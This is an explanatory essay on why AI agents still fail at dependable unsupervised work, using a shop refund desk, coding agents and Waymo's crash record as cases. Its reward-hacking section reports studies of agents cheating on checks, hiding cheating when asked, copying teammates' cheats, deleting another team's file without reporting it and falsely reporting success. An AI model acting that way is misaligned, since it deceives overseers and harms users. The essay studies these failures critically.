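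Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. For the shop that saves $5 on each request and loses $200 on each mistake, the right penalty would be 39 points, so the agent should act only when it is at least 97.5% sure.

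The argument about pretraining doesn't show that a finished product has to hallucinate. A model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and a refund agent can look up the order instead of recalling it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes other researchers' stronger result, a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some possible input. But because the proof covers all possible inputs, it can't tell us how often a model will make mistakes on refunds.

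New scoring rules might not be enough, because companies also train models on human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and models learn to give the confident one.

Training has partly fixed this problem. Recent models are much better calibrated, but on some work they have barely improved at discrimination, which means telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. The shop needs discrimination to decide which letters to send to staff.

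### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent keeps a record of its task so far and reads it before each step. A language model learns to continue text in a way that matches what came before, so a record full of mistakes might lead to more mistakes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns correctly when it answered without reasoning first. Models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly, but they had trouble keeping track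 of the total while doing both.

The team then rewrote the record. When it contained only correct totals, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but accuracy fell as the team added more wrong totals. Larger models did better with long records, but not with records full of errors. Accuracy declined in the same way with the randomness set to zero, so chance doesn't explain the decline.

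Reasoning models did much better. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier mistakes didn't affect them, even if every total in the record was wrong. In another test, the team gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step.

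Later experiments suggest that reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions first. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19%, but GPT-5's only from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. On another competition, GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong solution than without it. Telling models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy, and their new answers to a number puzzle still resembled the wrong one in structure.

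The two studies probably differ because the Qwen3 models never looked back at their earlier totals, while Cheng and colleagues' models had to read the wrong solutions, as an agent must when it tries to fix its own mistake.

Failed actions in an agent's record make it more likely to fail again, but the effect is smaller than it first appears. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, doing simulated household chores. The model succeeded in 40% of the runs that had no failed actions, and in 7% of those where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the record. Hard tasks also cause more errors, which could explain most of that difference. To test the effect of the record itself, the researchers paused runs partway through and added failed actions to it, without changing the simulated house or the number of moves left. This lowered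 the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than adding the same amount of harmless text.

Mistakes can also be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Deleting the record of a mistake before a retry therefore has a drawback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that this removes the explanation of what went wrong along with the bad example.

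Whether more training helps depends on what it rewards. Wang and colleagues trained several small models the usual way, by rewarding task success. In all six experiments, error text took up a larger share of the record after training than before. When they also rewarded runs in which more of the agent's actions were valid, the share fell below its original level in all six. Qwen3-8B's success rate on the household chores rose to 41%, compared with 31% after the usual training.

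This cause is easy to limit at a refund desk. A refund takes only a few steps, and the shop can start each letter with an empty record so that a mistake in handling one doesn't affect the next.

### What the instruction leaves out

A clerk who has worked at a shop for a year knows many things that aren't in the returns policy. For example, the shop might let regular customers keep a cracked kettle because the return postage costs more than the kettle is worth. An agent has only its instructions, what its tools can find and general information about what is usual elsewhere. When its instructions and tools don't cover something, it tends to do what is usual.

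One of Andrej Karpathy's main complaints about coding agents in October 2025 was that they kept trying to put back a standard component he had left out of nanochat, his new, compact program of about 8,000 lines for building a simple chatbot. He had left it out because his own code did the same job. The agents also added unwanted safeguards because most published code has them, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

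Agents also invent missing details when they could ask. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail. One found that when a request left out something a tool needed, models tended to make up a plausible value, much as most models in *Claw-Eval* simply picked one of the three Zhangs. Tests may encourage this kind of guessing too, because a test that scores only the final result gives no credit for a good question.

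Users who complain about AI agents often say the agents did more than they wanted. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as cases of overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. It rated about four-fifths of the incidents as minor or negligible. The reports are unverified complaints, so they don't show how often agents misbehave.

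Training can teach an agent to ask more often, but an agent that checked with staff about every letter would save them no work, even though it would make few mistakes. Training can't teach the shop's unwritten rules, because they aren't in any training data. Someone has to write them down, or the agent has to learn them on the job.

### Shortcuts that satisfy the grader

Reinforcement learning may teach an agent to satisfy a task's checks while violating the task's intent, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls "reward hacking". A refund agent rewarded for closing cases might learn to promise a payment, mark the case as resolved and never send the money.

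Better graders help, but they are hard to build. Many tasks have no answer key, so developers use another language model as the judge. Karpathy told Patel that a model trained against such a judge for long enough will almost certainly find bad answers that the judge scores highly.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives some of the rates below.

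| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little, but a nearly eightyfold range is too large to be noise. Capability probably explains some of the range, since an agent that can't do a task honestly has more reason to cheat, and several open-weight models were also near the bottom. But it can't explain everything, because Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's real work and still cheated five times as often here. Developers' training choices also seem to matter a great deal.

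The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 after testing five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. All five broke the rules in some runs, for instance by looking up the answer online. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and that the institute attributed the cheating largely to training methods and not just to capability. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

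Clear instructions reduce cheating but don't stop it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 33% of runs when the instructions didn't mention cheating. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated without any example to copy, after learning that work would count if it passed the visible tests. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", much as Cheng and colleagues' models followed solutions they knew to be wrong.

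These tests give agents unusual opportunities to cheat, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. That is still a lot for software that nobody watches, because a false report of success hides the failure from anyone who might have fixed it.

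It isn't clear how fast cheating is declining. OpenAI's models did much better in Gray Swan's test in December than in the UK test in July, but the tests are too different to compare. Gray Swan's results do show that a very capable model can have a low cheating rate.

### How coding agents improved within months

Coding agents show how quickly several of these problems can lessen at the same time. In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that agents were "not net useful" for nanochat. They were good at routine code, and they helped him rewrite one component in a programming language he didn't know well, where he had tests to catch mistakes. He expected agents to take about a decade to work as well as an employee or intern.

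Karpathy (2026) writes in *LLM Coding Notes* that in November he did about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and 20% with agents, and that by December the proportions had reversed. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* quotes him as saying that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that an agent spent 30 minutes building a video analysis dashboard that he thought would have taken a weekend three months earlier. By April, when he spoke at the event described in Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent's code.

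Karpathy was already using Claude and OpenAI's Codex every day in October, and newer versions of the same two products changed his mind. This suggests that an unreliable tool can become reliable without a fundamental discovery. His testimony is especially good evidence because he knows the technology well and had been publicly sceptical.

But it is one programmer's impression and doesn't give an error rate. It also compares different tasks. Nanochat was unusual code that had to be precise, while a dashboard is closer to the routine work that agents already did well in October. Karpathy may also have stopped correcting the code partly because he trusted the agent more and read its code less closely. When he did look, he found the code bloated and brittle.

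He also described a mistake that would have mattered in a real product. An agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which failed when a customer used a different address for each. An expert noticed the mistake, but a shop owner without programming experience might not have.

Coding is also the most favourable case, since Karpathy himself says that AI improves fastest at work whose results are easy to check. A customer who is refunded too much may never mention it, so some of the shop's errors would produce no signal to train on.

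### Which causes are giving way

Unlucky choices and mistakes that lead to more mistakes look like ordinary defects. Both become rarer as models get better at each step, and developers can limit the remaining failures by keeping tasks short. Cheating also looks like a defect, but one that is harder to fix. Some developers have made it rare, though even the best model in Gray Swan's test still cheated occasionally.

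It is harder to say whether more training would stop models from guessing. They are poor at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, which may be a deep limitation or may persist because few important tests reward doing better. It will be difficult to tell which until the major benchmarks penalise wrong answers.

Missing information has been the hardest cause of failure to fix, because better general training can't supply facts that nobody recorded. For a refund desk, developers can write down most of the unwritten rules and add the rest as mistakes reveal them. An assistant meant to handle any chore would face different unwritten rules in every household, and nobody will write them all down.

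## What is the case that the final stretch needs new abilities?

An agent can't follow a shop rule that nobody wrote down, and some researchers see this as a sign of a larger problem. They think dependable work requires abilities that current models lack, such as learning from experience or noticing one's own mistakes. If they are right, better training and product design will close only part of the gap. Most of their arguments count more against claim B, about an assistant that takes any chore, than against claim A, about a product with a bounded job, because developers can redesign a bounded job to avoid what a model does badly.

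### The cost of rare cases

Suppose the shop's developers fix the most common kinds of request first, and after *n* fixes the agent still mishandles 1/*n* of all requests. After 100 fixes, it mishandles 1%. Getting to 0.1% takes 1,000 fixes in total, and getting to 0.01% takes 10,000. If each fix takes a developer half a day, the first 100 take about ten weeks and the last 9,000 take about 20 years.

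The 1/*n* pattern is an assumption, which holds if the *k*-th most common kind of request makes up a share of the traffic proportional to 1/*k*². If the share falls faster, in proportion to 1/*k*³, each further nine takes only about three times as many fixes as the one before. If it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/*k*^1.5, each takes a hundred times as many. A shop could estimate its own curve by sorting a few months of requests into kinds.

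Dwarkesh Patel makes the economic version of this argument. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel replies that her lab prepares its slides in its own way, so it would need a custom training run for this task and another for the next. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for every small part of their job.

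Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further with their "big world hypothesis", described in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. On this view, the developers' list never ends, because new products, policies and frauds keep adding to it.

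The calculation assumes that each fix handles only one kind of case, which is its weak point. If each fix also handled nine similar kinds, the shop would need a tenth as many fixes, so it could reach one more nine with the same number. But the nine after that would still take ten times as many fixes. The number stops growing only if each fix removes a constant share of the remaining failures. Every nine then takes the same number of fixes, as in Karpathy's march of nines. If the share is 5%, that number is about 45.

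So the dispute is about how far improvement on one kind of case carries over to others. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel sees evidence of the same weakness in how AI companies spend their money. A supply chain of firms builds practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach would have no future if the companies were close to building a system that learns like a person.

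That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a company might pay for such training just to improve this year's product. Improvements also seem to spread widely across kinds of work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which includes projects in fields from architecture to audio, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and developers could hardly have achieved that by fixing one kind of project at a time. But the best agent still fails most of the projects, so the index is a poor guide to the last 1% of an easy job.

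A refund agent doesn't have to handle the whole long tail of requests. If it can't deal with 1% of 3,000 daily requests, the shop can send those 30 to staff. The long tail is mainly a problem for claim B, because a household has no staff to take the hard cases and its chores are far more varied. Self-driving cars are a long-running test of how such a tail shrinks.

### Learning on the job

Patel's best-known argument is that language models don't learn on the job as people do. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do small production jobs, such as tidying up transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. A person who started at that level would improve with feedback, but a model would not, so he still hired people.

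Patel compares teaching a model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn that way, however good the notes, but Patel says users have no other way to teach a model. A model picks up a writer's preferences during a session, then loses them when the session ends. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever agreed with him about the importance of learning, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had sounded more optimistic.

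In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the gap is one of degree. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own results and need more examples, but he saw both weaknesses shrinking. He also thought simple fine-tuning (extra training on a user's own examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems.

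Developers already have partial substitutes for an agent learning on the job. They can let the agent keep written notes, give it a longer record of its past work, or retrain the model more often.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether written notes helped AI agents handle 97 simulated banking requests. The bank's rules were spread over about 700 documents that the agent had to search. Each agent tried every request four times and wrote itself a short rule after each attempt. Mistral Large, a model that companies can run themselves, succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent without notes when it was told only whether it had succeeded. When it was also given the correct actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. The same kind of correction raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

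The three researchers work for the company that makes the note-keeping system, and the test suits notes unusually well because it repeated the same requests. Even so, most of the failures remained with notes. Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the requests. With notes and the correct actions provided after it failed, it solved 22 of these at least once but failed the other 62 on all four attempts. When the agent learned only from verdicts, it failed about one in eight of the requests it had solved on the previous attempt.

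Notes can also make a system perform worse. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model kept condensing its written memory. The memory helped at first, but as it accumulated, performance fell below that of a system with no memory. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes can supply information a model lacked, but that the model becomes more intelligent only when developers release the next version. A refund desk mostly needs the information, while picking a good podcast clip depends more on taste, which is hard to write down.

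Keeping a longer record avoids some of the loss from summarising. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers the argument that if new employees become useful after six months, a model might just need to keep six months of work in view. He doubts this will scale, because of the memory it takes. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, needs about 320 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word) it keeps in view. An hour of video is around a million tokens, which at that rate would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Newer designs can store much longer records, and Patel doesn't think model design is the main obstacle.

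*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels and inconsistent formats, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. An agent that works out the conventions needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

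To separate learning from plain ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its history and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a system that scored 40% without its history and 55% with it would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, 25.4% with its full history, but achieved 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 fell from 20.1% with its full history to 7.8% with a notepad. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than Sonnet 4.6, achieved 19.5% with its full history, though the margins of error overlap. Systems commonly stuck to an early mistaken belief after feedback had contradicted it.

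*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer professional assignments, with 120 tasks of five levels each. Later levels draw on what the agent did or learned in earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the levels and finishing 23.3% of the tasks. These figures sound worse than they are because the scoring is strict. A submission has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and an agent that fails a level twice forfeits the rest of the task. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about the same share of levels and finish 25% of the tasks. Since the later levels are harder, keeping that pass rate constant might require some learning. The exam can't measure how much the agent learned without a comparison run in which it forgets everything.

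Retraining puts the lessons into the model itself. The coding tool Cursor does this with its autocomplete, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns the same thing from all those users, which is what edits people accept. As of June 2026, Patel had seen no model that learned different things for different users, because one user provides too little data. He thinks self-distillation could help. This technique trains the original model to make the same predictions as a copy that still has a long session in its context, so that the model keeps the lessons after the session ends.

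For claim A, the existing substitutes may be enough. A refund desk has one set of rules, its mistakes recur, and developers can write a correction into the instructions or the code. A household's circumstances change, and it gives its assistant much less feedback. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, and therefore repeat errors and struggle with conflicting or outdated information. An assistant with this weakness could still be useful, but its owner would have to keep correcting it.

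### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026, Patel announced that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do well, because the problems are well defined and success is easy to measure.

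His view of what models lack hardly changed. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He had changed his mind about how soon the missing ability would arrive, because he now expected AI systems to do the research that would produce it. A commenter who had helped write *AI 2027* had made the same point under Patel's essay in June 2025, predicting that flexible learning would follow within the year once AI had automated AI research. At the time, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

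In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep speeding up progress if the supply of computing power and real data stayed about the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of such AI before 2029 above 50% and expects weaknesses such as slow learning to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

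All three are forecasting AI that can replace experts, which is much more than everyday software requires. But their debate does separate whether the final stretch needs a new ability from how soon that ability will arrive, two questions that people often confuse. Someone can believe, as Patel does, that a new ability is needed and also expect it within a few years.

### Understanding and unfamiliar cases

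Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's reliance on large neural networks, thinks language models are unreliable because they have no explicit model of the world. He means a record of things, their properties and their relationships that a program can look up and update. A conventional refund system has such a record, which might show that an order contained three items and that one has been returned. A language model has learned patterns in text instead, so on Marcus's account it does well on cases like those in its training data and fails on unfamiliar ones. One of his examples is that models could recite the rules of chess but still made illegal moves.

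A refund agent can avoid much of this problem because the scaffold gives it access to the explicit record. The model doesn't have to remember which item has been returned, and ordinary code can block a second refund for it. Marcus himself has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit, rule-based software. So he could be right about models on their own without that counting against claim A.

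Events in 2026 counted against the wider prediction that models break on unfamiliar cases. An AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, with no published solution to copy. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, because the rules of a problem are stated and a computer can check the proof. In a less tidy task from Asawa and colleagues, agents study a series of disease outbreaks and have to work out patterns that carry over from one to the next. Experts judged that the patterns were learnable, but none of the systems found them, apparently because they were misled by spurious correlations. Marcus's claim still holds for unfamiliar cases where nobody has stated the rules and there is no quick way to check the answer, which will be more common in a household than at a refund desk.

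In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy said that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of media, couldn't use computers properly and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable, and based his guess that solving them would take a decade on about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out.

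A year later, progress on that list is uneven. Results in mathematics and programming make the complaint about intelligence hard to defend, and Karpathy's own coding agents became useful within months. Computer use improved more slowly. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that this is because a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a piece of software, but Amazon would block them from practising on its checkout page. He expects much faster progress once AI can build accurate copies of common applications. Agents still rely mainly on notes and long records to remember what people tell them, with the limits described above.

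Other sceptics offer longer lists. One lists hierarchical planning (splitting a task into parts, and those into smaller parts), learning from video, data efficiency and generalisation, and says language models have made no progress on any of them. That no longer holds for planning, since agents can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Data efficiency still looks like a real gap, since even the optimists, as Patel describes them, accept that models learn about a millionth as much from each training example as people do. Putting reliability on the same list assumes that it is a separate ability that more training won't supply, which is what the argument has to show.

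Such lists have also been poor predictors of what training can fix. Patel recalls that in 2023 people often complained that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, which was true at the time but turned out to be fixable.

### Knowing when one is wrong

Any plan to send awkward cases to staff depends on recognising them. In 2023, Sutskever told Patel that if language models turned out to have a disappointing economic effect, it would be because they were unreliable and people had to double-check every answer. He didn't expect that to happen. A model that flagged its wrong answers would spare people most of the checking.

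An agent may be confident because it has missed what is unusual about a case. If it doesn't notice that somebody else paid for the kettle, the letter looks like an ordinary refund request and it has no reason to hesitate. Recognising an unfamiliar case may therefore require much of the understanding needed to handle it.

The standard is also demanding. Suppose the shop's agent gets one request in thirty wrong, and the shop wants to reduce this to one in a thousand by passing doubtful requests to staff who never make mistakes. The agent must then pass on 97% of the requests it would get wrong. If its confidence scores follow bell curves, an agent with a discrimination score of 0.75, about the best average in the Princeton study, would have to hand over roughly 83% of all requests. At 0.9 the share would be 54%, and at 0.99 it would be 11%.

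However, the shop can use fixed rules instead of relying on the agent to notice which cases need staff. It can send staff every gift, every payment above £100 and every customer with two open orders, however confident the agent is. These rules require neither general intelligence nor a better model. Today's discrimination scores may also be well below what training could achieve, since few major tests reward a model for admitting doubt. Greenblatt says self-checking is already improving.

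Outside rules work for claim A because the developers know roughly what can go wrong at a refund desk. For claim B, nobody can write rules in advance for chores they haven't thought of. A general assistant would have to depend much more on its own judgement of when to stop and ask, so that judgement is a far more serious problem for B than for A.

### Is everyday work "AI-complete"?

Computer scientists informally call a problem AI-complete if solving it fully would require solving artificial intelligence in general. The term is modelled on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody has a comparable proof for AI-completeness, so calling a problem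 AI-complete is a judgement about how much knowledge and reasoning it requires.

Open-ended everyday work plausibly needs new abilities. In his 2025 essay, Patel gave the example of doing a small business's taxes from start to finish. The assistant has to find receipts on different websites, email people about missing invoices, decide which purchases count as business expenses, ask the owner about doubtful ones and submit the form. None of these steps is intellectually hard, but together they take reading, tact, some knowledge of the law and a lot of common sense. An assistant that also handled every other chore a household might request would face some version of almost every kind of mental task. Anyone who accepts claim C, that such an assistant would already be generally intelligent, has in effect accepted this argument. The argument doesn't affect claim A, because the work of a refund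 desk isn't open-ended.

Machine translation is a reason to be careful with the label "AI-complete". It was once a standard example, because some sentences can't be translated correctly without knowing how the world works. Yet by the late 2010s, programs that nobody considered generally intelligent were translating most everyday text well enough to be useful. A problem can therefore be AI-complete as a whole and still have an ordinary engineering solution for most cases. But the hard sentences remained hard for longer, and unsupervised use depends on handling such cases.

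A more direct objection is that reliability and generality can exist without each other. People have general intelligence, yet Panko estimates that they get 2% to 5% of spreadsheet formulas wrong. An autopilot can only help fly an aircraft, but it does that dependably for hours.

The autopilot is a good precedent for claim A but not for claim B, because its dependability comes from being narrow. Engineers specify the conditions in which it works, and outside them it disconnects and hands control to the pilots. Handing over rare cases makes a system safe only if someone is ready to take them. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected as designed, but the surprised crew lost control and the aircraft crashed.

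Spreadsheets come closer to combining generality with reliability. People use the same program for budgets, rotas and wedding plans, and it hardly ever miscalculates. But users decide what to do and write the formulas themselves, and Panko found the errors in those formulas. A general assistant would have to take over the user's part of the work.

Human error rates can also be misleading, because they leave out what happens after a mistake. A good clerk often asks when a letter makes no sense, and usually stops making a mistake once a manager points it out. General intelligence may matter more for recovering from errors than for avoiding them. In that case, claim B depends mainly on whether an assistant can learn from correction and notice problems in time, and it might do both without general intelligence.

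## What does self-driving show about closing such a gap?

Self-driving cars impressed passengers in demonstrations many years before anyone could sell driverless rides. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early car from the Google project that became Waymo. He told Patel in October 2025 that the car drove perfectly and that he had thought a product was very close. He led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022.

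Waymo now sells driverless rides in 15 US cities, and its cars crash much less often than people do on the same streets. They do this without anything like general intelligence. But they still drive into closed freeway lanes, so both sides of the argument can cite Waymo's record.

### The march of nines

Karpathy blames the delay in self-driving on the "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes as much work as the last. A product may need five nines. In his five years at Tesla, the team gained two or three (he wasn't sure which), or one every 20 to 30 months. METR's trend implies that AI agents gain nines somewhat faster on short tasks, at one every 12 to 20 months.

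His rule implies faster progress than the long-tail calculation, in which each nine took ten times as many fixes as the one before. Suppose the second nine takes a year. The fifth arrives three years later if the work per nine is constant, but if the work grows tenfold each time, the fifth alone takes a thousand years.

Driving hasn't stalled like that, but its steady progress doesn't prove that each nine takes the same work, because the effort grew too. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Even if each nine required ten times as much driving experience as the last, a service growing that fast would gain one about every 17 months. Under the same assumption, a refund desk with a steady 3,000 requests a day would need ten times as long for each nine as for the last.

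### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
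| Injury, at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles, exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because it assumes that 32% are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

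Which drivers Waymo is compared with matters more. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, often in older cars. A sober professional in a new car would be a tougher standard, but Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with taxi drivers. The sample also includes only three serious crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles on US roads, so 271 million miles can't show much about them.

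Waymo's researchers published the method and results for the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. Other researchers can check the counts, because companies have to report these crashes to the US government. According to Waymo's summary of the study, injury crashes were 92% rarer for pedestrians, 82% rarer for cyclists and 96% rarer at intersections. Now that the cars have driven nearly five times as far, those figures have barely changed. The reduction in serious injuries grew from 85% to 95%, but chance could explain the difference.

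So Waymo doesn't seem to have gained another nine in that time, at least by this measure. One reason may be that better driving can't prevent many of the remaining crashes. Almost half of the injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in some of these a human driver presumably ran into a Waymo. Waymo was also expanding, so its cars may have made new mistakes on new streets about as fast as engineers fixed old ones.

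### Mistakes that the crash figures miss

Crash figures leave out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, but some Waymos drove past. The company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Because the fleet was growing, that count doesn't show whether the rate of incidents changed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Still, the fix evidently didn't cover every situation in which a car encounters a school bus.

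Closed roads have been a more persistent problem. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall here usually means a software update. Then three more Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on a different freeway. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the company's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

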